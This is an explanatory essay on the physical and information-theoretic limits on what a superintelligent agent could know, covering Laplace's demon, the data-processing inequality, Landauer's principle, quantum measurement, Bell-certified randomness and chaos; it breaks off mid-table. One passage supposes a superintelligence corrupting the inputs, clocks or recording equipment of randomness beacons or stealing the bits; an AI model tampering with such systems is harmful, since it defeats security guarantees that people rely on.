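# Physical limits on what even a superintelligence could know or reconstruct

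## Laplace's all-knowing intellect and what it would need

Laplace's demon is an imagined intellect that knows where everything in the universe is at a single instant and what forces act on it, and calculates everything else from that. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in 1814, and later writers added the word "demon". The English edition of Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902) says that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intellect, and that it would know the past as well as the future.

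The passage comes near the start of a book about chance, where Laplace contrasts the intellect with the human mind. Astronomy gave him a faint idea of what the intellect could do. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted its next approach to the Sun for around the beginning of April 1759. The comet came back that year. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that only ignorance makes it look random. But he also wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intellect he had imagined, which is why it needs a theory of probability.

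A superintelligence here means an agent that reasons far better than any human but obeys the same physics. It runs on hardware, has a location, and receives signals only after a delay. Some arguments about what such an agent could do still bring it close to Laplace's intellect, because they rest on the often unstated premise that it knows, or can infer, almost any fact its plan needs. Whether this near-omniscience assumption is reasonable depends on the plan, and on which advantages of Laplace's intellect an agent inside the physical world could share.

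### What the demon has that other agents lack

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) divides the demon's powers into observational omniscience (it knows the true starting state), dynamical omniscience (it knows the true law by which that state changes) and computational omniscience (it can calculate any later state as fast as it likes). The demon also stands outside the world it predicts, an advantage that is easy to overlook because Laplace never mentions it.

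Laplace listed forces and positions but left out velocities, and without its velocity, no one could work out where a ball in mid-air will land. In 1758, the Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich had already required the position, speed and direction of every particle (van Strien, 2021, *Was physics ever deterministic?*). The data must also cover a large region of space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who notices the blue light of Sirius and decides to stay outdoors a little longer. A month earlier, that light had not yet entered the solar system, so a perfect description of the solar system at that time would not have determined her decision. If nothing travels faster than light, determining what happens at one place a month ahead requires knowing the state of everything within one light-month, or nearly 800 billion kilometres in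 every direction. To determine the whole future, the data would have to cover all of space.

Exact laws matter because a nearly correct law can give badly wrong forecasts. Frigg and colleagues imagine two apprentices of the demon forecasting the density of fish in a pond. The Freshman Apprentice assumes that if r is this week's density as a fraction of the maximum, next week's is 4r(1 − r). The true rule contains a small extra term, but over one week the two rules never differ by more than 0.005. They ran both rules from the same 1,024 slightly different starting densities to represent uncertainty in measuring the pond. After four weeks the two sets of forecasts still overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped at all, and the Freshman was giving high probability to densities that did not occur.

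The Senior Apprentice has the true rule and the same imprecise measurements. She cannot name the exact density at week eight either, but her probabilities are still reliable enough to bet on. So in this pond, a slightly wrong rule does more harm than slightly wrong measurements. The pond is a harsh test because its rule is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow quickly. An error of the same size would matter much less in a system that settles into a steady state.

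The intellect would also need laws that allow only one outcome. Newton's equations give a unique path from a given start only if the forces vary smoothly enough with position, a condition that van Strien notes writers often overlook. According to *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014), also by van Strien, Laplace could not have proved uniqueness because the necessary theorem came later; he relied instead on the philosophical principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. Whether the actual world is deterministic is still disputed. Deterministic laws generally work in both directions, so the present state fixes the past as well as the future. For the demon, retrodiction (inferring an earlier state from a later one) is then the same kind of calculation as prediction.

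Laplace's only stated requirement for computation was that the intellect be vast enough to analyse the data. An agent that wants to act on a forecast must also finish the calculation before the event.

An intellect outside the world also avoids the problem of having to predict itself. A predictor inside the world must account for its own calculations and whatever it does after reading the results. The physicist David Wolpert has proved theorems about such predictors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes determinism from predictability, since the present may fix every later event even if no agent within the world can work out what those events will be.

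### Measuring ignorance

Laplace used probability to measure ignorance. People who know different things about the same urns can therefore give different probabilities for the same draw. If one of three urns is full of black balls and the other two are full of white, someone who knows only this gives one chance in three that a ball from the third urn will be black. Someone who also knows that the first urn holds white balls gives one chance in two, and someone who knows that the first two both hold white balls is certain.

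The rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives is Bayes' rule, which appears in Laplace's essay as the "Sixth Principle":

P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

The bar means "given". A wet street at dawn makes rain overnight more probable, by an amount that depends on how likely rain was beforehand and how often the street is wet for other reasons. Laplace's worked example is an urn that holds, with equal probability, either two white balls or one white and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and sees white both times. Two white balls would produce that result every time, and a mixed pair would produce it one time in four, so the probability of two white balls rises to 4/5 and that of a mixed pair falls to 1/5. An ideal reasoner with the same starting assumptions and the same two draws would also give two white balls a probability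 of 4/5.

Physicists distinguish a system's microstate from its macrostate. The microstate is the complete physical description of the system, down to every particle. The macrostate is a coarse description, such as temperature and pressure, that fits very many microstates. In a pack of cards, the exact order of all 52 is like a microstate, and "well shuffled" is like a macrostate.

Entropy is the number of bits still missing when an agent knows only the macrostate, or only a probability for each possibility. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Lecture notes from Harvard University define entropy similarly as the information needed to complete the microstate beyond what is given. If the possibilities have probabilities p, the entropy H is the sum of p × log₂(1/p), which equals log₂ N for N equally likely possibilities. The roll of a fair die has an entropy of about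 2.6 bits, and the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards about 226. The logarithm makes the entropies of independent systems add. For example, two dice have 36 joint states, and log₂ 36 is twice log₂ 6.

The count also depends on how many states an instrument can distinguish. *What is Information?* (2016) gives the example of a coin, which has one bit of entropy if only heads and tails count, and three if the device can tell eight states apart. By comparison, hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure has about 23 unknown bits per molecule, according to the mathematician John Baez (2024). A litre of the gas holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so an agent that knows its temperature and pressure perfectly still lacks more than 5 × 10²³ bits of information about its microstate.

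The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits that observing one reveals about the other. It equals the entropy of X minus the average entropy that remains once Y is known, or I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Looking at the top card of a shuffled pack reveals 5.7 bits about the order of the pack and leaves about 220 bits unknown.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose X is some fact about the world, Y is the data an agent has about it, and Z is whatever the agent produces from the data: a summary, a reconstruction, a best guess. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

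I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

If Z comes from Y alone, it cannot carry more information about X than Y does. This theorem is the data-processing inequality, and its proof takes two lines. Y and Z together carry the same information about X whichever is read first. Reading Z first gives I(X;Z), the information Z carries about X, plus whatever Y adds. Reading Y first gives just I(X;Y), because Z adds nothing once Y is known. What Y adds cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference," the engineer Yao Xie writes in *Lecture 4* of a course at Duke University.

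A clerk tosses a fair coin 100 times, writes the number of heads on a slip of paper, and keeps no list of the tosses. The full sequence contains 100 bits of information, and the slip reveals about 4.4 of them on average. If the slip reads "50", about 10²⁹ sequences fit, all equally likely. A child who picks one at random has the same chance of being right as any other agent that has only the slip. A better reasoner would do the arithmetic faster and know exactly how little the slip revealed, but its guess would be no better. The proof applies regardless of who does the processing or how.

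Fano's inequality, which Xie derives from the same theorem, converts missing bits into a minimum error rate. Any guess at X must be wrong with probability at least (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂(number of possible values of X), which is about 94.6 per cent for the clerk's coin. The guesser's real chance of success is far smaller than the roughly 5.4 per cent this bound allows.

How much a summary loses depends on the question. Suppose the coin may be bent and an agent wants to know how strongly it favours heads. The slip is as good as the full list for this purpose, because once the total is known, the order of the tosses carries no further information about the bend. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The same slip is almost useless for recovering the order, so a claim that data are "lost" means little unless it specifies what they were needed for.

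Laplace saw a version of the effect in hearsay. He imagined a report passing through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, and put the probability of the event at the end of the chain below one in eight. He thought historians paid too little attention to this. The loss looks even worse in bits. If the report is a yes or no, with both equally likely at first, and each witness reverses it one time in ten, the first witness's version carries about 0.53 bits of information about the truth. The twentieth's carries about 0.0001, which is all that even a brilliant historian could learn from that version alone.

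The theorem holds only if everything the agent uses about X comes through Y. With a second witness, a photograph or relevant background knowledge, the agent can learn more. Pieces of evidence can also provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. Two independent coin tosses reveal nothing about each other, but to someone who knows how many heads the pair showed, either toss reveals on average half a bit about the other. An able reasoner may find a great many such combinations that a human would miss. The inequality then applies to the whole collection of evidence, which can contain much more information about X than it first appeared to.

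### Information-theoretic, computational and practical limits

The clerk's slip is an example of an information-theoretic limit, which comes from missing data, so no amount of thinking can remove it. With a computational limit, the data determine the answer, but extracting it takes more work than the agent can do. For example, the product of two prime numbers determines both primes, but someone who has only the product may need a very long time to find them. Practical limits come from cost, lack of access, poor instruments or lack of time, as when a letter is locked in an archive. Money, persuasion or better engineering can remove them.

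The data-processing inequality covers only missing data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, and the program used no human games, so by the standard accounting it gained almost no information. Yet it ended up with megabytes of learned numbers and superhuman play, because it had used a great deal of computation to work out consequences already implied by the rules.

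Pseudorandom generators show the same gap from the other side. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can tell from true randomness. An agent with unlimited computation could try every seed and predict the rest of the string, while one with realistic resources sees only noise. (That generators of this strength exist is a conjecture, though much of cryptography relies on it.)

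An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how missing data and limited computation can both restrict prediction. They used a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. They ran it for four steps on a row of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and trained a language model to predict the final row from the others. With h cells hidden, the model's error fell to h bits and stopped there. No model could have averaged less, because nothing in the input revealed the hidden cells. The computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were testing all 2ʰ possible values of the hidden cells. More computing power, or a better method if one exists, would let a model reach the minimum sooner but would not reduce it.

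Of the three kinds of limit, only the information-theoretic kind is unaffected by cleverness. Better algorithms can push back a computational limit unless someone has proved that the problem requires a minimum amount of work, and most hard problems have no such proof. But an information-theoretic limit applies only to a particular body of evidence. A superintelligence could not get more out of the clerk's slip, but it could work out where else to look, and a video of the clerk's table would restore all 100 bits. Without a video, recovering the tosses would depend on whether they left some other trace.

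## Measuring the present state of the world

Laplace assumed that his intellect knew the state of the universe, without considering how it would get the data. An agent inside the universe has to collect data with instruments, wait for signals to arrive, and store the results in physical memory. Even under classical physics, a complete description of a small object would take a great deal of resources. Quantum mechanics adds limits that more resources can't remove.

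### A snapshot of a litre of air

A litre of room air contains as many molecules as the earlier litre of hydrogen, but more bits are missing per molecule. Standard thermodynamic tables give the air an entropy of about 8 joules per kelvin. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, dividing by k ln 2 converts this to bits, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The result is roughly 8 × 10²³ bits, or 33 per molecule.

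Those bits would fill five billion hard drives of 20 terabytes each. A memory that stored one bit per atom would still need 16 grams of carbon, about 13 times the weight of the air.

Measuring the molecules is harder than storing the result. They are about 3 nanometres apart, so ordinary imaging would need light with a wavelength of about that size. One photon of such light carries nearly ten thousand times the kinetic energy of a typical air molecule. That is enough to knock electrons out of the molecule, so the imaging would destroy the state it was meant to record.

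The agent would also have to be quick, because each molecule collides with others about seven billion times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross a box ten centimetres wide, and in that time an average molecule collides twice. A detector at the wall therefore records molecules that have since changed course. The agent could update an old snapshot if the snapshot were exact, the box were perfectly sealed, and the agent could calculate the nearly 10³² collisions per second as fast as they happened.

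### The cost of erasing a bit

Energy turns out to be a smaller obstacle. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and an operation sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one. But the laws of mechanics never turn two different states of a whole isolated system into the same state, so the difference must survive somewhere. If it survives in another memory cell, Lloyd points out, the computer has only moved the bit. If it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, their entropy rises by at least k ln 2, which is one bit in physical units. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T means adding heat of at least

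kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules or so. Erasing the whole snapshot would therefore take at least 2.3 kilojoules, which an electric kettle uses in about a second. Real memories use far more, but the physical minimum is hardly a barrier. The agent would fail to find enough storage, reach the molecules or keep up with their motion long before energy became a problem.

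The minimum applies only to operations that destroy information. Lloyd notes that John von Neumann was wrong to guess, in the 1950s, that every logical operation dissipates kT ln 2 of energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which have no such minimum. An agent with enough blank memory could therefore take one snapshot of a litre of air without using energy for erasure. If it took a new snapshot after every collision time and overwrote the last one, the erasures alone would take about 16 trillion watts, or about four-fifths of the rate at which humanity uses energy.

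### Maxwell's demon

Landauer's principle also resolves an older puzzle about what someone could do with knowledge of individual molecules. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being controlling a door between two chambers of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one chamber warms and the other cools although nobody has done any work. This appears to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Lord Kelvin later called the being a demon.

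Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. The demon slides a partition into the middle and finds the molecule in one half or the other, a result that takes one bit to record. The demon then lets the molecule push the partition into the empty half. The molecule draws heat from the surroundings as it pushes, and the demon gains kT ln 2 of work.

The demon's memory now holds one more bit. To run in a cycle, the demon must erase that bit, which takes at least the kT ln 2 of work it has just gained. A demon with a large blank memory can delay the erasure, but it uses up blank memory as it extracts work. At kT ln 2 per bit, complete knowledge of the litre of air would in principle let the demon extract 2.3 kilojoules of work, which is also the minimum needed to erase that knowledge.

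### The delay of light

No signal travels faster than light, so an agent never observes the present state of anything at a distance. It sees the Moon as it was 1.3 seconds ago and the Sun as it was about eight minutes ago. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth's surface, and about 100 through glass fibre. Adding sensors does not remove the delay, because their reports still have to reach the place where the agent combines them. If the agent is spread over several continents, each part has a slightly different and outdated picture of the rest.

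The delay matters more for things that change quickly. In 67 milliseconds an air molecule collides nearly 500 million times, while the temperature of the room stays practically the same. Recording that temperature also takes little data, about ten bits for a reading between 0 and 100 degrees to the nearest tenth. The contents of a warehouse and the position of a ship also change slowly and take little data to record. Locked doors or missing sensors may hinder a plan that depends on such facts, but these practical limits have little to do with the resources needed to record a microstate.

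### Quantum measurement and the uncertainty principle

In quantum mechanics even a perfect instrument with unlimited time cannot read everything about a system. The smallest example is a qubit, a system with two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. Its general state is a combination

|ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

where a and b are complex numbers and |a|² + |b|² = 1. A measurement that distinguishes |0⟩ from |1⟩ gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². This is the Born rule. The measurement also leaves the qubit in whichever basic state it found, so a second look just repeats the first answer, and a and b are gone.

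The outcome need not be random. Galvão, de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Random Number Generators*, give the example of a particle prepared with a definite spin along one axis. A measurement along that axis gives a certain result, and a measurement along a perpendicular axis gives an unpredictable one. Some pairs of properties are never both definite, and for position x and momentum p the uncertainty principle gives the trade-off as

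Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

where Δ stands for the spread of possible results and ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

The uncertainty principle applies to quantum states themselves, so even a gentler instrument could not avoid it. Quantum mechanics contains no state in which the spreads in position and momentum are both small enough to violate the inequality. This limit is easy to mistake for a disturbance caused by the measuring instrument. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) quotes a 1932 letter in which the 19-year-old Alan Turing attributed it to "our instruments being made of atoms and electrons themselves".

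Quantum uncertainty has a large effect on air molecules. If an agent measures the position of a nitrogen molecule to within 0.1 nanometres, about a quarter of its width, the velocity is uncertain by at least 11 metres per second. By the next collision, the position is uncertain by 1.6 nanometres, four times the molecule's width. A less precise position measurement allows a smaller uncertainty in velocity, but even the best compromise leaves the position uncertain by nearly 0.6 nanometres at the next collision. The agent therefore cannot reliably tell whether the molecule will hit a particular neighbour, and later collisions magnify the error. The effect is much smaller for a milligram grain of sand. If the agent knows the grain's position to within a nanometre, the minimum uncertainty in its velocity would shift it by only about two centimetres over the present age of the universe.

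### Copying and reading an unknown state

An obvious way round the damage done by measurement would be to copy the state first and measure the copies. The no-cloning theorem rules this out for unknown states. Suppose a machine could copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit:

|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Quantum evolution is linear, so what the machine does to a combination follows from what it does to the parts. Now feed it |+⟩, the equal combination (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. It must produce

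(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

Two real copies of |+⟩ would also contain the terms |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩. The machine has instead produced an entangled pair, two qubits whose joint state cannot be separated into a state for each. More generally, one machine can copy two different states only if they are perfectly distinguishable. Printed letters and computer files meet that condition well enough, so people can copy them freely. Aaronson considers it an unsolved scientific question whether the theorem puts any interesting limit on scanning a brain.

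The second limit concerns how much an agent can read out of a quantum state. Describing the state of 50 qubits takes 2⁵⁰ complex numbers, more than 10¹⁵ of them, which might suggest that 50 qubits could hold an enormous library. They could not, because of a bound that Alexander Holevo proved in 1973. Suppose a sender chooses a message x with probability pₓ and encodes it in a state ρₓ, and a receiver makes any measurement at all and gets Y. Then

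I(X;Y) ≤ S(ρ) − Σ pₓ S(ρₓ) ≤ n

Here ρ is the average of the encoded states, S is the quantum version of entropy, and n is the number of qubits. Fifty qubits yield at most 50 bits. If sender and receiver already share entangled qubits, each qubit sent can deliver two bits, but the receiver has to measure two qubits to get them.

Carl Helstrom found the corresponding limit for telling two states apart. If a system is equally likely to be in state |ψ⟩ or state |φ⟩, the best possible measurement identifies it correctly with probability

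P = ½ (1 + √(1 − |⟨ψ|φ⟩|²))

The quantity |⟨ψ|φ⟩|² measures how much the states overlap, from 0 for perfectly distinguishable states to 1 for identical ones. For |0⟩ and |+⟩ it is ½, so P is about 85.4 per cent. Even with exact knowledge of both candidate states and unlimited computing power, the agent will be wrong about one time in seven.

If whoever prepared the state made more than one copy, the agent can choose between two known candidates more reliably. With N copies the overlap falls to (½)ᴺ, so two copies raise the success rate to 93 per cent, and ten leave an error rate of about one in 4,000. To identify a wholly unknown qubit, the agent has to estimate probabilities from many measurements, each of which uses one copy and gives a yes-or-no answer. An estimate good to about one percentage point can take 2,500 copies, and the agent needs one for each of three different axes.

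The number of copies needed to describe an arbitrary quantum state grows exponentially with the number of qubits. A reasonably accurate description of an arbitrary 50-qubit state takes at least on the order of 2⁵⁰ bits, and by Holevo's bound each copy supplies at most 50, so the agent needs at least some 20 trillion copies. It can manage with far fewer if it wants to answer only a limited set of questions about the state, or if it already knows that the state has a simple form. A laboratory source can also produce billions of copies. But a particular atom in a gust of wind provides only one copy of its state, and an agent that did not measure it at the time has no other copy to measure later.

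### Is the outcome unknown, or not yet a fact?

Physicists disagree about whether a measurement of |+⟩ that gives 0 reveals a value that was there beforehand. The answer affects what sort of limit the Born rule is.

On collapse views, the result did not exist until the measurement created it. The state |+⟩ described the qubit completely, so Laplace's intellect could have known everything there was to know a moment earlier and still been unable to predict the result. On the many-worlds view, which goes back to Hugh Everett in 1957, the state never collapses. It evolves deterministically into one branch in which the observer sees 0 and another in which the observer sees 1. An intellect outside the universe could calculate both branches in advance, but there would be no single result for it to predict.

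Hidden-variable theories come closest to Laplace's determinism. In David Bohm's 1952 version, particles always have definite positions, which determine every outcome in advance. But if the positions are initially distributed according to the usual quantum probabilities, given by the Born rule, no observer within such a world can learn them well enough to predict outcomes better than those probabilities allow. The theory also needs influences that act instantaneously over any distance. *Full randomness from arbitrarily deterministic events* (Gallego, Masanes and colleagues, 2012) therefore classes it as incompatible with the principle that instantaneous communication is impossible.

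For an agent inside the world, the three views give the same odds, and those odds are exact if the agent knows the state. Aaronson distinguishes this "merely probabilistic" unpredictability from a stronger kind, in which nobody can even put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. Exact odds are often enough for prediction. Nobody can tell when one radium atom will decay, but in a sample of 10²⁰ atoms, the fraction left after a thousand years is predictable to about one part in ten billion. Quantum randomness spoils a plan only if the plan depends on a single event or on something a single event can set off.

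### How a Bell test certifies randomness

Statistical tests alone cannot show that nobody could have predicted a string of bits. *Certified randomness in quantum physics* (Acín and Masanes, 2017) describes a dishonest supplier who generates a long string of excellent random numbers, saves it on a memory stick, and sells the stick inside a box as a random number generator. The output passes every statistical test, but the supplier already knows every number.

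Bell tests are named after the physicist John Bell, who published the underlying theorem in 1964. A simple version is a game for two separated devices. Each receives a random input bit and must return an output bit before any signal from the other could arrive. The devices win if their outputs differ when both inputs are 1 and match otherwise.

Suppose each device carries a prepared list with an answer for either input. To win in the three cases where at least one input is 0, all four answers on the two lists must be the same. The devices then lose when both inputs are 1. Devices with prepared answers can therefore win at most 75 per cent of the time, even if they use different lists in different rounds. Devices that share entangled particles can win up to 85.4 per cent of the time.

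If an outsider could have predicted both devices' answers to every possible input, those predictions would be a prepared list, and the devices could not have won more than 75 per cent of the time. A higher rate over enough rounds shows that no such list existed for at least some of those rounds. The further the rate exceeds 75 per cent, the more randomness the outputs must contain. Acín and Masanes explain that at the quantum maximum, the devices must be measuring a perfectly entangled pair uncorrelated with anything else in the world, so each device's output is a perfect random bit. A mathematical procedure called an extractor then condenses a long, partly random record into a shorter one that is almost perfectly random.

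The argument doesn't require the user to know how the devices work, but it does require that the inputs be independent of the devices and that the devices not communicate during a round. Experimenters usually rule out communication by placing the devices too far apart for light to travel between them during a round. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) also lists accurate clocks and distance measurements, and faithful recording equipment that nobody has tampered with.

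The experiment needs random inputs to certify randomness, but the inputs can be less random than the outputs. *Free randomness can be amplified* (2011) showed that partly random inputs are enough if they are already fairly close to perfectly random. Gallego and colleagues then proved that in an ideal experiment without noise, inputs with any randomness at all can produce bits as close to perfectly random as the user wants. They conclude that if instantaneous signalling is impossible, either everything in the world is predetermined or some events are fully unpredictable.

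The first alternative, superdeterminism, would mean that the experimenters' inputs and the particles' behaviour had been arranged together since the beginning of the universe. No experiment can exclude it. But it would do little to help an agent predict the bits, because the agent would still have to find and read the arrangement. Acín and Masanes report that if the inputs are free and no signal can travel faster than light, no theory can predict quantum outcomes better than quantum mechanics does.

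### Certified-randomness experiments

The first demonstration of certified randomness produced 42 random bits in about a month, using two trapped ions a metre apart. *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reports extracting 1,024 random bits from a Bell test that used entangled photons and had none of the usual loopholes.

The technique has since become a public service. Kavuri and colleagues run a randomness beacon in Boulder, Colorado, with photon detectors about 110 metres apart. Each request runs about 15 million rounds in a minute and yields 512 certified bits. In its first 40 days the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and most of the failures came from software errors. Several independent organisations record each step in linked logs, so none can alter the result undetected. Mitchell (2025), in *Trustworthy public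 randomness from loophole-free Bell tests*, describes the beacon's output as the first publicly verifiable randomness and gives lotteries as one use.

At ETH Zurich, Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of imperfect inputs in *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification*. They linked two superconducting qubits with a 30-metre cold tube and ran 1.34 billion rounds in about nine hours. Their devices won the equivalent of 78.4 per cent of rounds in the game above, and from these rounds they extracted 20.4 million random bits. The guarantee holds even if an adversary could have guessed each input bit correctly up to 50.75 per cent of the time, a much larger flaw than the manufacturer specifies for the generators they used.

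*Nature* published the work in May 2026. The university's press release, carried in The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Say They've Achieved Perfect Randomness* (2026), called the result certified perfect randomness. More exactly, the output is within one part in a trillion of perfect, provided the inputs were no worse than assumed and the rest of the set-up was sound. Commercial quantum generators usually give a far weaker guarantee. Galvão and colleagues note that the measuring equipment in those generators always mixes some ordinary noise into the quantum signal, and the user has to rely on a model of the device to separate the two.

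Another approach needs only one device and relies on a computation being difficult. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, sent randomly chosen circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit quantum computer and required quick replies. The computer took 2.2 seconds per circuit on average, while Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one. The group checked a sample of the replies on supercomputers and certified 71,313 bits of entropy. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) describes a later protocol that also works with weak input randomness, and whose assumptions about the adversary's computing power need to hold only while the experiment runs.

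If a superintelligence found a much faster way to simulate the circuits, it could fake the remote computer's replies and know every bit in advance, but better reasoning would not help it predict the bits from Boulder or Zurich. To learn them, it would have to corrupt the inputs, the clocks or the recording equipment, or steal the bits from the disk after they were generated.

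## How chaos turns tiny errors into large ones

Every measurement has some error, and how long a forecast stays useful depends on how that error grows. If a navigator misjudges a spacecraft's speed by a millimetre per second, the predicted position is off by 86 metres after one day and 860 metres after ten. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially. An error of one millimetre that doubles every day reaches a metre after ten days and a kilometre after twenty. At that rate, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

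### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

Take two copies of a chaotic system that start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. After a time t, the distance between them is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical copies of a system move apart. More exactly, it is the long-run value of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) for copies that start infinitely close together, where δ₀ is the initial distance between them and δ(t) is the distance at time t. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

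Suppose an agent can tolerate an error of up to Δ. Its forecast stops being useful when δ₀e^(λt) reaches Δ. Dividing both sides by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of precision, so every tenfold improvement in measurement adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, whether the error falls from a metre to ten centimetres or from a nanometre to a tenth of one. If an agent's starting error is a thousandth of the error it can tolerate, it must cut the starting error to a millionth of that tolerance to double its horizon, and to a trillionth to double it again.

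*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) describes a convention that useful predictions last two or three Lyapunov times. An error grows about 7-fold in two Lyapunov times and 20-fold in three, so the convention suits forecasts that start with an error of roughly 5 to 14 per cent of the largest acceptable error. An agent with much better data can make useful predictions further ahead.

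In a chaotic system, errors grow, but the separating paths must also keep coming back together, according to ChaosBook, a graduate textbook. They do so when the motion cannot leave a limited region. Once the error is as large as that region, it cannot grow further, and the formula no longer applies. The exponent is also an average, so over a short stretch an error may grow faster than the formula predicts, or even shrink.

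The Freshman Apprentice's rule for the fish pond, 4r(1 − r), has a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2 per week, which means that each week, on average, errors double and the forecaster loses one bit of information about the density. A density known to three decimal places can be forecast about ten weeks ahead, and one known to six places about twenty.

This rule is unusual because it has an exact solution, which gives the density in week n without working through the weeks before it:

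rₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √r₀)

The shortcut does not extend the forecast horizon. The factor 2ⁿ multiplies any error in the starting value, and Angelidis and colleagues prove that each extra decimal digit of precision adds only about 3.3 steps, the same as in the step-by-step calculation. They do remove the rounding errors that build up inside a computer, by converting the rule into a related one that a computer can follow with exact fractions. The forecast then stays accurate indefinitely if the starting density is known exactly, but nobody can measure a real pond that well, and exact computation cannot supply the missing digits.

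### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a simple game to argue that chaos limits any intelligence. A ball bounces without friction between three fixed disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius of R = 2 cm, and the gaps between disks are L = 5 cm wide. The player launches the ball once and tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

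Suppose the ball is a small distance d to one side of its predicted path. It then meets the disk at a point that is further round the edge by an angle of at least d/R. The surface there is tilted by the same angle, which turns the outgoing path by twice as much, or 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

(2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the ball starts 10⁻¹⁰ metres from its intended position, about the width of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is at least 5¹² times larger, or about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the centre of the next disk could miss it.

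Measuring the launch a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about nine bounces, since 5⁹ is roughly two million. ChaosBook points out that some launches in the same game would keep the ball in play forever. For example, a ball launched exactly along the line joining the centres of two disks bounces back and forth between them. But any error in aim grows at least fivefold at each bounce, until the ball escapes or hits the third disk.

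### The quantum limit for a heavy ball

Heninger says that nobody could place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle becomes relevant at that scale. This would be a fair estimate for a single atom, but quantum uncertainty is already tiny for a grain of sand, and a pinball weighs about 80 grams. If an agent knows the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, quantum mechanics requires its velocity to be uncertain by only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. If the ball moves at one metre per second, this uncertainty shifts it by less than 10⁻²⁴ metres by the time it reaches the next disk.

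The size of atoms also doesn't limit how well an agent can know the position of a large object. That position is the average over all the object's atoms, which can be far more definite than the position of any one of them. Gravitational-wave detectors already measure movements much smaller than a proton in 40-kilogram mirrors.

A better estimate of the quantum limit comes from Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*. They consider balls of radius r and mass m that travel a distance l between collisions at speed v. If the position of each ball is uncertain by a at the start, the sideways uncertainty when two of them meet is

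Δb = √2 (a + ħl/(2amv))

The first term is the uncertainty in position, and the second is the drift caused by the uncertainty in velocity. Making a smaller reduces the first term but increases the second, so there is a best compromise, at a = √(ħl/(2mv)). Each collision then multiplies the uncertainty by about 1 + 2l/r. After

n = ln(r/Δb) / ln(1 + 2l/r)

collisions, it is as large as a ball, and quantum uncertainty affects which ball takes part in the next collision.

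For an 80-gram pinball moving at a metre per second, the same method gives a smallest starting uncertainty of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. This is ten million times smaller than an atom, but it extends the prediction by only about ten bounces. The table compares this result with Albrecht and Phillips's estimates.

| System | Growth per collision | Smallest quantum uncertainty (metres) | Collisions until it dominates |
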